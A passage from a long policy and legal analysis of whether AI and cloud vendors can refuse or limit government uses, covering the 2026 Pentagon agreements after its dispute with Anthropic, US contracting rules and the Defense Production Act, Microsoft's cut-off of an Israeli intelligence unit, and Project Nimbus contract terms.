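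On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services for "lawful operational use" on its classified networks. It later added Oracle. A Pentagon official told the Los Angeles Times that formal contracts with some of the companies were still to come (*Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon*, 2026). OpenAI said its part of the announcement referred to its existing agreement.

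| Company | Date | Reported terms | Still secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | By 23 February 2026 | Lawful operational use | Any limits on use and any control xAI kept |
| OpenAI | 27 February, amendment announced 2 March | All lawful purposes, with limits on surveillance, weapons and automated decisions; OpenAI runs the safeguards | Most of the contract, including the oversight section |
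| Google | 27 April | Any lawful government purpose; a statement of intended use; no veto; filters adjusted on request | The full text |
| Nvidia | Announced 1 May | Covers its Nemotron models; use must respect civil liberties, constitutional rights and the law | The full text |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Reflection | Announced 1 May | Lawful operational use | Any limits on use |

Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) noted that Microsoft and Amazon had long worked with the military on classified systems, and that it was unclear how much the announcement changed for them. Nvidia and the startup Reflection were new to this work. Newsmax also reported that one company, which its source did not name, had obtained a requirement that humans oversee missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously.

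Michael told CNBC that guardrails were "negotiable" with each company as long as they fit the government's own values and restrictions. So the Pentagon accepted some written limits. It may have objected to Anthropic's because they would have barred some lawful uses.

The full contracts would show whether that is the reason. Warren asked Hegseth to provide them by 20 July, and to say whether any of the eight companies had received terms that the Pentagon refused to give Anthropic. In September The Intercept was still waiting for the classified-network documents of every company except OpenAI. The Google and xAI papers it had received contained no oversight section like OpenAI's.

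### Employees object

About 70 OpenAI employees signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided" in support of Anthropic while their company was negotiating, according to Tom's Hardware. Townhall later counted almost 500 signatures from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI made the deal anyway, then strengthened the surveillance clause within days. Altman said he wanted to make the point clear because "there was so much focus on this". Some of that focus came from employees, but lawyers, reporters and customers who joined a boycott called QuitGPT were also criticising the company.

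Google's employees had less success. More than 600 of them asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reject all classified work, and Google signed its agreement the same day. More than 20 of the signatories were directors or vice presidents, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The employees argued that nobody at Google could find out how the military used the company's models on secret networks. Anthropic's evidence in court suggests that this concern was justified.

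A similar protest had worked in 2018. About 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage, and Google abandoned the contract. The company then pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms, but it dropped the pledge in February 2025. In 2026 it said it was "proud" of its national security work, according to Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign*. The 2026 petition was much smaller, and OpenAI and xAI had already signed agreements with the Pentagon, so Google's managers could expect the Pentagon to get its AI even if Google refused.

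Employees at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory in London, then asked management on 5 May to recognise two British unions. Their demands included an independent ethics body and the right to refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*. Talks failed, and on 12 November the unions asked a government committee to order a ballot, which could bring union membership to roughly 1,000 staff. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout.

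Even a successful ballot would have limited effect on military contracts. British law requires an employer to bargain over pay, hours and holidays with a union recognised in this way, but it does not give the union a say in the employer's choice of customers.

Some employees left instead. A Google director resigned in June over the military contracts (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, followed in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). The BBC found others who had left or were leaving. Google has not announced any change to the agreement in response.

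### Replacing Anthropic

The Pentagon had agreements with two replacements by the time it banned Anthropic, but moving the work took most of the year. On 10 September Michael estimated that 90% of classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The work in Palantir's Maven system had moved "months ago". ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on 31 August on GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform where Anthropic's dispute began (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

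Michael said Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He gave no test results, and he had good reason to describe the change favourably. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. That official attributed the difference to features GenAI.mil lacked, such as AI agents and access to email, so the comparison is weak evidence about which model is better.

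Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of the Pentagon's future work, but the Pentagon can still use other companies' models. A refusal has the most effect when a customer depends on one supplier, and Michael now says that depending on one model was a mistake regardless of the dispute. Warren cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to give up its conditions. The Pentagon already has several suppliers under contract, so it could much more quickly replace the next one that refuses.

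The Pentagon's lack of alternatives may also have helped OpenAI negotiate. On 27 February the Pentagon was about to lose the model it relied on most, and OpenAI was one of few companies that could supply a replacement. Google negotiated two months later, when the Pentagon already had agreements with OpenAI and xAI, and reportedly accepted weaker terms. Google may simply have wanted less, but the timing is consistent with OpenAI having had more bargaining power.

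Anthropic's refusal did not keep investors away. The company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That might make other vendors somewhat more willing to refuse, though few have as strong a business.

### Whether the companies could refuse together

If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on Anthropic's two prohibitions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use a weaker model or try to compel one of the companies. There is no public sign that the companies tried this. The employees' open letter came closest, but its signers did not control the contracts. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms OpenAI had received, but those terms included the all-lawful-uses clause.

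An agreement among competitors to refuse would probably be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a joint refusal to sell except on common terms is a classic example. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had together stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. Their customer was also a government, and they argued that their refusal was a political statement.

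AI companies could reply that they wanted to protect the public and were not asking for more money. In 1982, the Supreme Court protected a political boycott by Black residents of Mississippi who had stopped shopping at white-owned businesses. But those boycotters were customers demanding equal rights, whereas the AI companies are competing sellers. A safety argument may not help either, because in 1978 the Court rejected engineers' claim that they had to ban competitive bidding to keep buildings safe. No court has ruled on a joint refusal by AI companies, and a careful lawyer would advise them against it.

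A joint refusal would also strengthen the Pentagon's complaint about democracy. Hegseth told senators that Anthropic's position was like "Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at", as Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies* reported. The military can buy from another manufacturer if only one sets such limits, but if all of them do so together, a few executives have effectively made national policy.

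Each company can still refuse on its own, and all of them can lobby Congress together without breaking antitrust law. In its July statement, OpenAI supported legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons and said companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". A statute would apply to the Pentagon whichever model it used, so a company that supported the same limits would not lose a contract to a more accommodating rival for doing so.

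## Contract rules and laws that limit a vendor's right to refuse

A company can turn down a government contract for almost any reason, but once it has signed one, federal purchasing rules make it hard to stop work, even if the company believes the government is breaking the agreement. Most of these rules are decades older than the dispute with Anthropic, and agencies apply them to purchases of office furniture as well as AI.

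### The duty to keep working

Federal agencies usually buy commercial software under the seller's normal licence, as long as the licence is consistent with federal law and meets their needs. A usage policy can therefore become part of a government contract, and an agency that ignores it can be in breach. But the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main purchasing rulebook, limits how the seller can respond. FAR 52.212-4, the standard clause for commercial products, requires a contractor to "proceed diligently with performance" while a dispute arising under the contract continues. FAR 52.233-1 imposes a similar duty in other contracts. These clauses keep a contractor, such as a shipyard building a destroyer, from stopping work to gain leverage in a payment dispute.

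The duty may not cover every dispute. Lawyers have traditionally read "arising under" to mean disputes for which a contract clause provides a remedy, such as a change in the work. Under general contract law, a serious enough breach by one side frees the other from performing. In *Malone v. United States* (1988), a federal appeals court excused a painting contractor who had stopped work after a government official misled him about whether his painting was acceptable. But relying on this principle is a large risk. If a judge later decides that the government's breach was minor, the company is in default, and the agency can charge it the extra cost of a replacement.

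The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the catalogue contracts that agencies across the government buy from, restricts software suppliers further. Its version of the commercial clause, GSAR 552.212-4, adds terms to every supplier's licence agreement. The supplier may not revoke, terminate or suspend the government's rights on its own unless the contract allows it. A supplier that thinks an agency is in breach must pursue a claim under the Contract Disputes Act and keep performing in the meantime.

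A company must first submit its claim to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the government. If the officer rejects it, the company can go to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. It can ask for money or a ruling on what the contract means, but neither body can readily order an agency to stop what it is doing. A developer that sells through another company usually has to rely on that company to bring a claim on its behalf.

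Copyright law doesn't offer a way around this, because Congress has limited the remedy for government infringement to money, and the award can be small. The US Navy installed graphics software from the German company Bitmanagement on hundreds of thousands of computers without following a licence condition on tracking its use. Bitmanagement sued in 2016 and asked for about $155 million. The courts agreed that the Navy had infringed its copyright but awarded $154,400, based largely on how much the Navy had used the software. The case did not end until 2025. An AI company that objects to surveillance would have even less to gain from such a lawsuit, since its complaint isn't about lost sales.

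The government, by contrast, can leave whenever it likes. FAR 52.212-4 lets it end a contract "for its sole convenience". It must then pay for the work done and the reasonable costs of stopping, but not for lost profits. Many contracts also run for one year with several optional years, and the agency alone decides whether to use the options. A vendor that wants to leave in the first year may therefore have to keep supplying the agency for four more. There are good reasons for this imbalance. Taxpayers shouldn't have to pay for things the government no longer needs, and a veterans' hospital shouldn't lose its records system because a supplier has changed its mind.

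### Prototype agreements

The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI were "other transactions", a type of agreement that falls outside most of these rules. Under 10 U.S.C. 4022, the Pentagon can use them to develop prototypes and then move successful ones into production without a new competition. Congress created this power partly to attract companies that would not accept ordinary government contracting.

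The FAR clauses on disputes and termination don't apply automatically to these agreements. The two sides write their own, so a company can ask for the right to suspend service over a breach, or to leave on a few months' notice. OpenAI says it could end its contract if the government violated the terms, which would be surprising under a standard contract but is plausible under an agreement of this kind. But the Pentagon can also insist on terms harsher than the FAR's, and courts are still working out which disputes over these agreements they can hear. A company's protection depends mainly on how much the Pentagon wanted its product when they signed.

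### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

Hegseth narrowed that freedom for Pentagon vendors in a strategy memorandum. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the memorandum instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". It gave them 180 days to do so.

A memorandum like this binds the Pentagon's staff, not the companies. Contracts already signed stayed the same unless the company agreed to an amendment or the Pentagon ended the contract and offered a new one. Pentagon negotiators could no longer give up the provision to get a better model, though OpenAI's contract suggests they could still add other language beside it. A future secretary could quickly withdraw the memorandum.

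Congress has not written the same rule into law. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which it passed in December 2025, covers the security and assessment of the military's AI models but leaves vendors' usage terms to negotiation.

### GSA's clause for the rest of the government

On 6 March, a week after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, GSA released a draft clause that would have brought a similar rule to civilian agencies. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), numbered GSAR 552.239-7001, would have required a vendor to grant the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use its AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The clause would have overridden any vendor policy that conflicted with it.

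The licence was irrevocable only for the length of the contract. The vendor would have kept ownership of its model, and the government would have accessed it through "agreed-upon methods", so the weights could have stayed on the vendor's servers. Even then, the vendor would have lost most of its legal right to use the controls that come with hosting the weights.

Under the draft, an AI system also "must not refuse" to produce an answer because of its vendor's "discretionary policies", but the vendor would not have had to retrain the model or alter its weights to comply. A vendor would therefore have had to switch off any separate filter that enforced its own policy, but could apparently have kept a refusal trained into the model. This distinction is odd because it gives vendors a reason to move their restrictions from software that is easy to adjust into weights that are not. The D.C. Circuit's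 later ruling on supply chain risk gives them a reason to do the opposite.

Some of the draft's privacy terms would have made misuse harder to discover. Vendors would have had to follow "eyes off" procedures, which let their staff look at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident. The government would have seen a log of each access. Vendors also could not have used the data to inform their "business decisions". These are sensible protections for records such as tax files, but if an engineer came across a disturbing request while fixing a fault, the vendor might not have been allowed to withdraw because of it.

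GSA allowed an agency and a vendor to agree to change the licence terms when placing an order, so an agency willing to accept a ban on mass surveillance could have added one. The vendor would have needed the agency's consent for each order.

#### The comments and the revision

In its letter *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation expressed "grave concerns" about the draft and singled out the licence for any lawful purpose. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that companies also disliked the licence, as well as a ban on foreign AI components that would have covered even open-source data and research.

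The clause would also have made small suppliers responsible for the AI developers they relied on. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to guarantee that the AI developer behind its tool followed the whole clause, although its only agreement with that developer was a set of click-through terms it could not negotiate. If the developer had enforced its usage policy against the department, the company would have been the one in breach.

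GSA published a much narrower version on 17 June. The licence was still irrevocable, but new wording limited it to the "specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Venable's list of the rights in the new licence does not include the ban on refusals, which suggests GSA had dropped it. GSA also stated in the revised clause that vendors need not disclose their model weights, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

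The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence. In August, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported on objections from Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. By then, the most prominent complaints were about open-source models and a requirement that AI systems follow "unbiased AI principles".

#### The clause in force

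GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and issued the clause on 28 September as a class deviation, an agency-wide departure from its regulations. The clause works as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal rule, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. It took effect on 19 October for new GSA solicitations for a language model, or for a product in which one is a material feature. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that commenters' reactions mixed relief with worries about how the clause would work in practice.

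Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) compares the final clause with the June draft and lists three changes to the intellectual property terms. None concerns the government's licence, so the June limit on the licence's scope probably survived. The clause still overrides a vendor's commercial agreements where they conflict with it, and the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* confirms that this includes terms of service and click-through agreements.

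Whether a usage policy conflicts with the clause will often depend on how the agency describes the work. A vendor's ban on facial recognition doesn't affect an order for translating documents, but under an order for "investigative support" it might block something the agency has paid for, and the vendor would probably lose the argument. Vendors that care about their policies now have a strong reason to negotiate over the description of the work.

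The final clause also lets the government suspend its use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed this only until the vendor fixed a performance problem. Vendors gained no similar right. They must tell the government within seven days about any material change that significantly weakens a model's safety guardrails, so GSA evidently thinks some of those guardrails protect the government too.

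Companies with older contracts may also have to accept the clause. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that contracting officers may add it to existing contracts and GSA will update its catalogue contracts through mass modifications, which send the same change to many suppliers at once. A supplier ordinarily has to agree before its commercial contract can be changed, but a supplier that refuses may lose its place in the catalogue.

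### When a vendor discovers a breach

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits orders an AI model through GSA to draft letters to claimants. The vendor's usage policy forbids using the model to cut off anyone's benefits unless a person reviews the case. Six months later, a vendor engineer fixing a fault finds that another office in the agency has been using the model to score claimants for likely fraud. Payments stop automatically when a score passes a certain level. The agency's lawyers believe this is legal.

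Under GSA's ordinary terms, with the policy attached to the contract, the vendor has a good argument that the agency is in breach. The vendor should write to the contracting officer, who may not know what the fraud office is doing and may stop it. This would probably resolve many problems, since agencies want to avoid explaining to Congress why a machine cancelled a disabled veteran's benefits.

If the officer defends the scoring, the vendor can file a claim asking for a ruling that the contract forbids the scoring. The officer normally has 60 days to decide a small claim and can take longer over a large one, and an appeal may last years. Meanwhile, the vendor must keep the model running, including for the fraud office, so it cannot close the account. Adding a filter that blocks only the scoring could also count as suspending part of the government's rights. The vendor has a much stronger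 case for leaving the filter on if it was already part of the product when the agency bought it.

If the vendor suspects that the scoring is illegal after all, it can also tell the agency's inspector general or a member of Congress. A federal law, 41 U.S.C. 4712, protects contractors' employees who report violations of law or abuses of authority connected with a federal contract, though it doesn't cover work for the intelligence agencies. The engineer could report the scoring under this law even if the vendor's managers preferred to keep quiet. Talking to a newspaper is riskier, because the law protects disclosures to officials but not to journalists, and the contract may treat the data as confidential.

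Finally, the vendor can leave when its obligations end. GSA's catalogue contracts have traditionally let either side cancel on 30 days' notice, but the vendor must still complete the orders it has already accepted. The scoring could therefore continue until this order ended.

The March draft would have weakened the vendor's position from the start. The licence for any lawful purpose would have overridden the vendor's policy on human review, so the agency would not have been in breach if the scoring was lawful. The vendor could not have filed a claim based on its policy, and using a filter to enforce the policy would have broken the contract. The rules on government data might also have prevented the vendor from acting on what the engineer saw. It could still have reported suspected illegality, asked the agency for an exception or declined later orders, and any tendency to refuse that it had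 trained into the model would have remained.

Under the clause now in force, assuming the June licence survived, the vendor regains one useful argument, which is that the agency ordered a model for drafting letters, not for scoring claimants for fraud. This argument does not rely on the vendor's usage policy. But the vendor would still have to keep the model running while the claim went ahead, and the agency could respond by ordering "claims processing" the following year.

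### The Defense Production Act

The government may still have power over a vendor that declines new work. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the military could get steel and machinery ahead of civilian customers.

The Defense Production Act's most relevant power, in 50 U.S.C. 4511, lets the president require companies to accept and perform contracts he considers necessary for national defence, and to put them ahead of other orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he thinks necessary. A company that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, which would be negligible for Anthropic, but its executives could face up to a year in prison.

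Other parts of the act let the government demand information from companies and pay them to expand production. In 2023, President Biden issued an order that used the information power to make AI developers report on their most powerful models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Requiring a report is a much smaller step than forcing a company to supply a model.

#### The same product on new terms

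The government's case would be strongest if it asked only for the existing model without the contractual restrictions. Anthropic was already supplying Claude Gov, so it could clearly perform the contract. The statute lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he finds necessary, and a government lawyer would argue that those conditions can include removing a vendor's usage policy.

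Anthropic could reply that the act covers the order in which customers are served, not the terms of the contract. The Commerce Department's regulations under the act (15 CFR part 700) let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic's two prohibitions had always been part of its terms for the Pentagon, so it could call them regularly established. The government would answer that the phrase refers to terms like price and delivery, and that the department could rewrite its regulations anyway. The government has a real chance of winning on the statute's wording, though it would be asking a court to approve a use quite far from the act's usual purpose.

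#### A different product

An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain military requests would be much harder to defend. The same regulations let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply, and a Claude without its trained restrictions is arguably such an item. The government could cite Trump's use of the act in 2020 to make General Motors produce ventilators, which the company had never sold. But General Motors was already preparing to build them with a medical company and did not fight the order in court, so this is weak evidence of what a judge would allow.

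TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit case, suggests that the Pentagon may have violated the First Amendment by compelling Anthropic to alter its "expressive product". Apple similarly argued in 2016 that forcing its engineers to write code was forcing them to speak, after the FBI got an order for it to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so no higher court decided the question. A government lawyer would compare retraining a model to changing the fuel mixture in an engine, which nobody considers speech. Courts have not settled which comparison is better. Anthropic often describes Claude's character and values, which would probably help its side.

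A court order to retrain a model would not guarantee a good one. Retraining takes skilled judgment, and researchers who thought the work was wrong could resign. The government can make a factory deliver identical valves and count them, but it would struggle to prove that a reluctant laboratory had not done its best.

Hegseth chose the supply chain risk designation instead, and the government never used the act against Anthropic. The two threats were hard to reconcile because, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out, using the act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it. Several other AI companies are now willing to work on the Pentagon's classified networks, so it has little reason to force an unwilling one. That could change if one company built a model far better than its rivals' and declined to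 sell it to the military.

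## Microsoft, Google and Amazon in Israel: one withdrawal and one contract against it

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some of the cloud and AI services an Israeli intelligence unit was using, after journalists reported that the unit had built a mass surveillance archive on them. Few large technology companies have publicly withdrawn a service from a government because of how the government used it. A month later the same journalists published details of Project Nimbus, a contract that reportedly forbids Google and Amazon from cutting off Israel's services for this reason. US purchasing rules make it hard for a supplier to suspend a federal agency, and Israel seems to have negotiated similar protection.

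### The stored phone calls

Unit 8200 intercepts communications for the Israeli military, much as the National Security Agency does for the United States. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that the unit had been storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, since 2022, and that it was recording millions of calls a day in Gaza and the West Bank. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli military intelligence, according to TRT World's *Israel uses Microsoft to store “a million calls an hour”*.

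By July 2025, the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands and Ireland, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio. It is unclear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026).

Nobody can use an archive of that size without software to search it. The Associated Press reported that the military used Azure to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance. Analysts could then check the results against Israel's own AI targeting systems. Anonymous Unit 8200 sources told The Guardian that the archive had helped the military prepare air strikes, and anonymous intelligence sources also described its use in blackmail and detentions. Israeli coverage describes the unit's purpose as fighting terrorism,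 a legitimate aim for an intelligence service, but a system that records millions of calls a day mostly records people who have nothing to do with terrorism.

The project began with a meeting in 2021 between Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Yossi Sariel, who then commanded the unit. Microsoft then set aside a separate area of Azure for the project. Some Microsoft employees described working daily with the military's contractors on the system's security. Microsoft says that Nadella did not know what kind of data the unit planned to store.

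### How Microsoft found a breach without reading the files

Microsoft employees had been protesting the company's Israeli military business for months under the name No Azure for Apartheid, and Microsoft fired two of them for interrupting its fiftieth anniversary celebration in April 2025. In May, after interviewing dozens of employees and reading internal documents, Microsoft (2025) reported that its first investigation had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken the company's terms or that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on the Israeli government cloud that other companies supported.

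The May review missed the phone calls even though they were on Microsoft's own servers, so those blind spots do not explain the omission. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, offers a better explanation. Staff in Israel, some of them veterans of Unit 8200, appeared to understand the military purpose of the work, but the reviewers had not learned this when they questioned employees. Executives had to consider whether those staff had concealed it, which would mean the review had relied on the people with the most reason to do so.

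On 15 August Microsoft opened a new review under the law firm Covington & Burling, and its president, Brad Smith, announced the first results to employees on 25 September. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) wrote that the company had never opened the ministry's files, because it had promised its customers privacy. The reviewers instead examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These included information about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands, and they supported "elements of" The Guardian's reporting.

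A cloud company charges customers for what they use, so it knows how much storage each one has, in which country, and which AI services it pays for. Suppose a military account holds thousands of terabytes in the Netherlands and buys a great deal of speech transcription. Someone who has just read about an archive of phone calls will recognise the pattern, but others might assume that the account holds training videos or backups. Smith thanked The Guardian because some of its sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not get without breaking its promise of privacy.

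The protests pressured Microsoft into investigating, but the May review cleared the company. The leaks provided a named unit, a location and a type of data, which the Covington team could check against the accounts. Some of that information came from inside Israeli military intelligence, so Microsoft's ability to enforce its terms depended partly on some of its customer's staff being willing to talk to reporters.

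Microsoft acted without proof of what the files contained. According to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms. A supplier that has promised not to read its customers' files cannot get the evidence a court would normally want before imposing a penalty. If it insisted on that evidence, it could not enforce its terms against any customer that keeps its work secret.

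### What stopped, what continued and where the data went

Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but has not published a list of them. The block covered only Unit 8200, not the rest of the military, according to Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*. Smith said that Microsoft would continue its cybersecurity work for Israel. In its final summary, Microsoft still listed software, professional services, cloud services and AI, including translation, among its supplies to the defence ministry. If another unit took over the same surveillance work, Microsoft would have to detect it again.

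Human rights groups thought this was too little. In a letter published in Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025), Amnesty International, Access Now and others asked Microsoft to suspend all business that was contributing to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies.

Unit 8200 may have kept its archive. The Guardian later reported that the data appeared to have left the Netherlands after the newspaper published its investigation, and its sources said the unit planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's summary mentions reports of a planned move to a competitor but doesn't name one. Nobody has publicly confirmed that Amazon received the data. Amazon says it does not discuss its customers without their consent and cannot see their workloads. EFF, a digital rights group, wrote that Amazon had not acknowledged its request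 for information.

Fifty days passed between The Guardian's report and the cut-off, and Microsoft's investigation was public for the last six weeks of that period. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection, which a large data centre could have, would carry 11,500 terabytes in about eleven days. Microsoft could have acted sooner, but it would have been acting against an important customer in wartime on the basis of a newspaper report alone. The delay let Microsoft gather some evidence of its own, but it also gave the unit time to move its data, so the storage may already have been empty when Microsoft disabled it on 25 September.

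The move also made it harder for outsiders to investigate. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which oversees Microsoft because the company's European headquarters are there. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland* reports the council's allegations that the processing facilitated war crimes and that Microsoft obscured evidence of illegal data processing. A European regulator can still demand Microsoft's records, but it would be much less likely to get to examine an archive that has left Europe.

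### Consequences inside Microsoft

Microsoft later investigated its own Israeli office. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that a team from headquarters had examined the sales staff who dealt with the defence ministry. Headquarters suspected that local managers had not been open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems, and it feared legal trouble in Europe. The country manager, Alon Haimovich, left, as did several managers responsible for governance. Globes also reported that Microsoft France would temporarily run the Israeli office, but company sources denied this to Ynet. Microsoft declined to comment to either outlet.

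In early June Microsoft announced that the Covington review was complete and its factual findings had not changed. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026) reported that the company promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts. Microsoft also promised to look at how it manages employees' security clearances outside the United States, and to review its policies when circumstances change, such as when a customer goes to war. The Decoder noted that the published summary did not mention the departures in Israel.

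Microsoft had also opened an anonymous channel, Trusted Technology Review, where any employee can report suspected misuse of its products. This could bring the company information that previously went to reporters. It is unclear whether employees will trust the channel, because Microsoft had fired protesters, and sources in the August investigation said that colleagues who objected to the military work were ignored or reassigned.

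Microsoft also lost business. Globes reported estimates that Israeli defence units had moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple products such as office software. Globes expected the ministry to renew Microsoft's contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026. Madhyamam's *Microsoft signed $125m contract with Israel during first year of Gaza genocide* describes a 2024 software licence deal that runs until 2027, citing a Middle East Eye report on Israeli budget documents. The two reports may concern different contracts. Either way, the ministry found Windows and Office harder to give up than Azure storage.

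### What Google and Amazon agreed to in Project Nimbus

In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud and AI services to Israeli government agencies, including the security services and the military. The contract runs for an initial seven years, and both companies built data centres in Israel for it.

Three months before winning the Nimbus contract, Google assessed the risks in a confidential report. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) quotes the report's warning that Google would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its services. Google could not restrict what information the government moved to the cloud, and the government could use the services for any purpose that did not violate the law applying to it, which would be Israeli law. Business for Social Responsibility,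 a consultancy Google had hired to vet the deal, recommended withholding AI from the Israeli military. Google went ahead, and by 2022 its full set of AI tools was available to Israeli government customers, including the defence ministry.

After winning the contract, Google wrote in another internal report that Israel could extend it to as long as 23 years, with "limited ability for Google to walk away". If Google's terms conflicted with the government's requirements, the reading most favourable to the government would prevail. Google would also set up a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive government information that they could not share with the rest of the company. Like Anthropic's cleared engineers, they might be unable to tell headquarters about misuse.

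In October 2025 the journalists behind the Unit 8200 story described Israel's contract with Google and Amazon, drawing on leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry that included a finalised version of the contract. *No restrictions and a secret wink*, +972's article as republished by The Wire, reports that the companies may not restrict Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service or they later change their policies. A company that cut Israel off would face a lawsuit and heavy financial penalties. According to a finance ministry analysis, Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology.

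This resembles the all-lawful-uses clause that Anthropic refused, with an explicit penalty for suspension added. Israeli officials drafted it because they worried that a foreign court might order a supplier to stop, or that executives might give in to employees or shareholders and decide that a customer "is causing them damage", as one document put it. Microsoft's decision four years later was roughly what they had feared. Google and Amazon reportedly won the contract over Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept these conditions.

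Google insists that Israel must follow its acceptable use policy, which prohibits violating other people's legal rights. Both this and the leaks could be true, since the policy could apply to Israel even if the contract forbids Google to enforce it by cutting off service. In its internal assessment, Google thought Israel was unlikely to break the policy because a government "should not be posting harmful content itself". Google seems to have been thinking of viruses and sexual images, which are very different from a secret archive of phone calls.

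Google also says Nimbus is not aimed at classified or highly sensitive military work. According to its internal reports, Nimbus covers unclassified work for the defence ministry and the security service Shin Bet, and classified work falls under a separate contract code-named Natrolite. Google did not tell The Intercept whether it was involved in Natrolite.

### The coded payments

Israeli officials also prepared for foreign criminal investigations, in which a court could order Google or Amazon to hand over Israel's data. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American cloud companies even when the servers are abroad. Courts often forbid the company to tell its customer about such an order.

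The leaked documents describe a way around that prohibition, known as the "winking mechanism". Within 24 hours of handing over the data, the company must pay Israel a sum in shekels that matches the investigating country's telephone code, with zeros added to make four digits. The company would pay 1,000 shekels after an order from the United States (+1) and 3,900 after one from Italy (+39). If the court's order prohibited even that signal, the company would pay 100,000 shekels (about $30,000), which would tell Israel that some country had its data but not which one.

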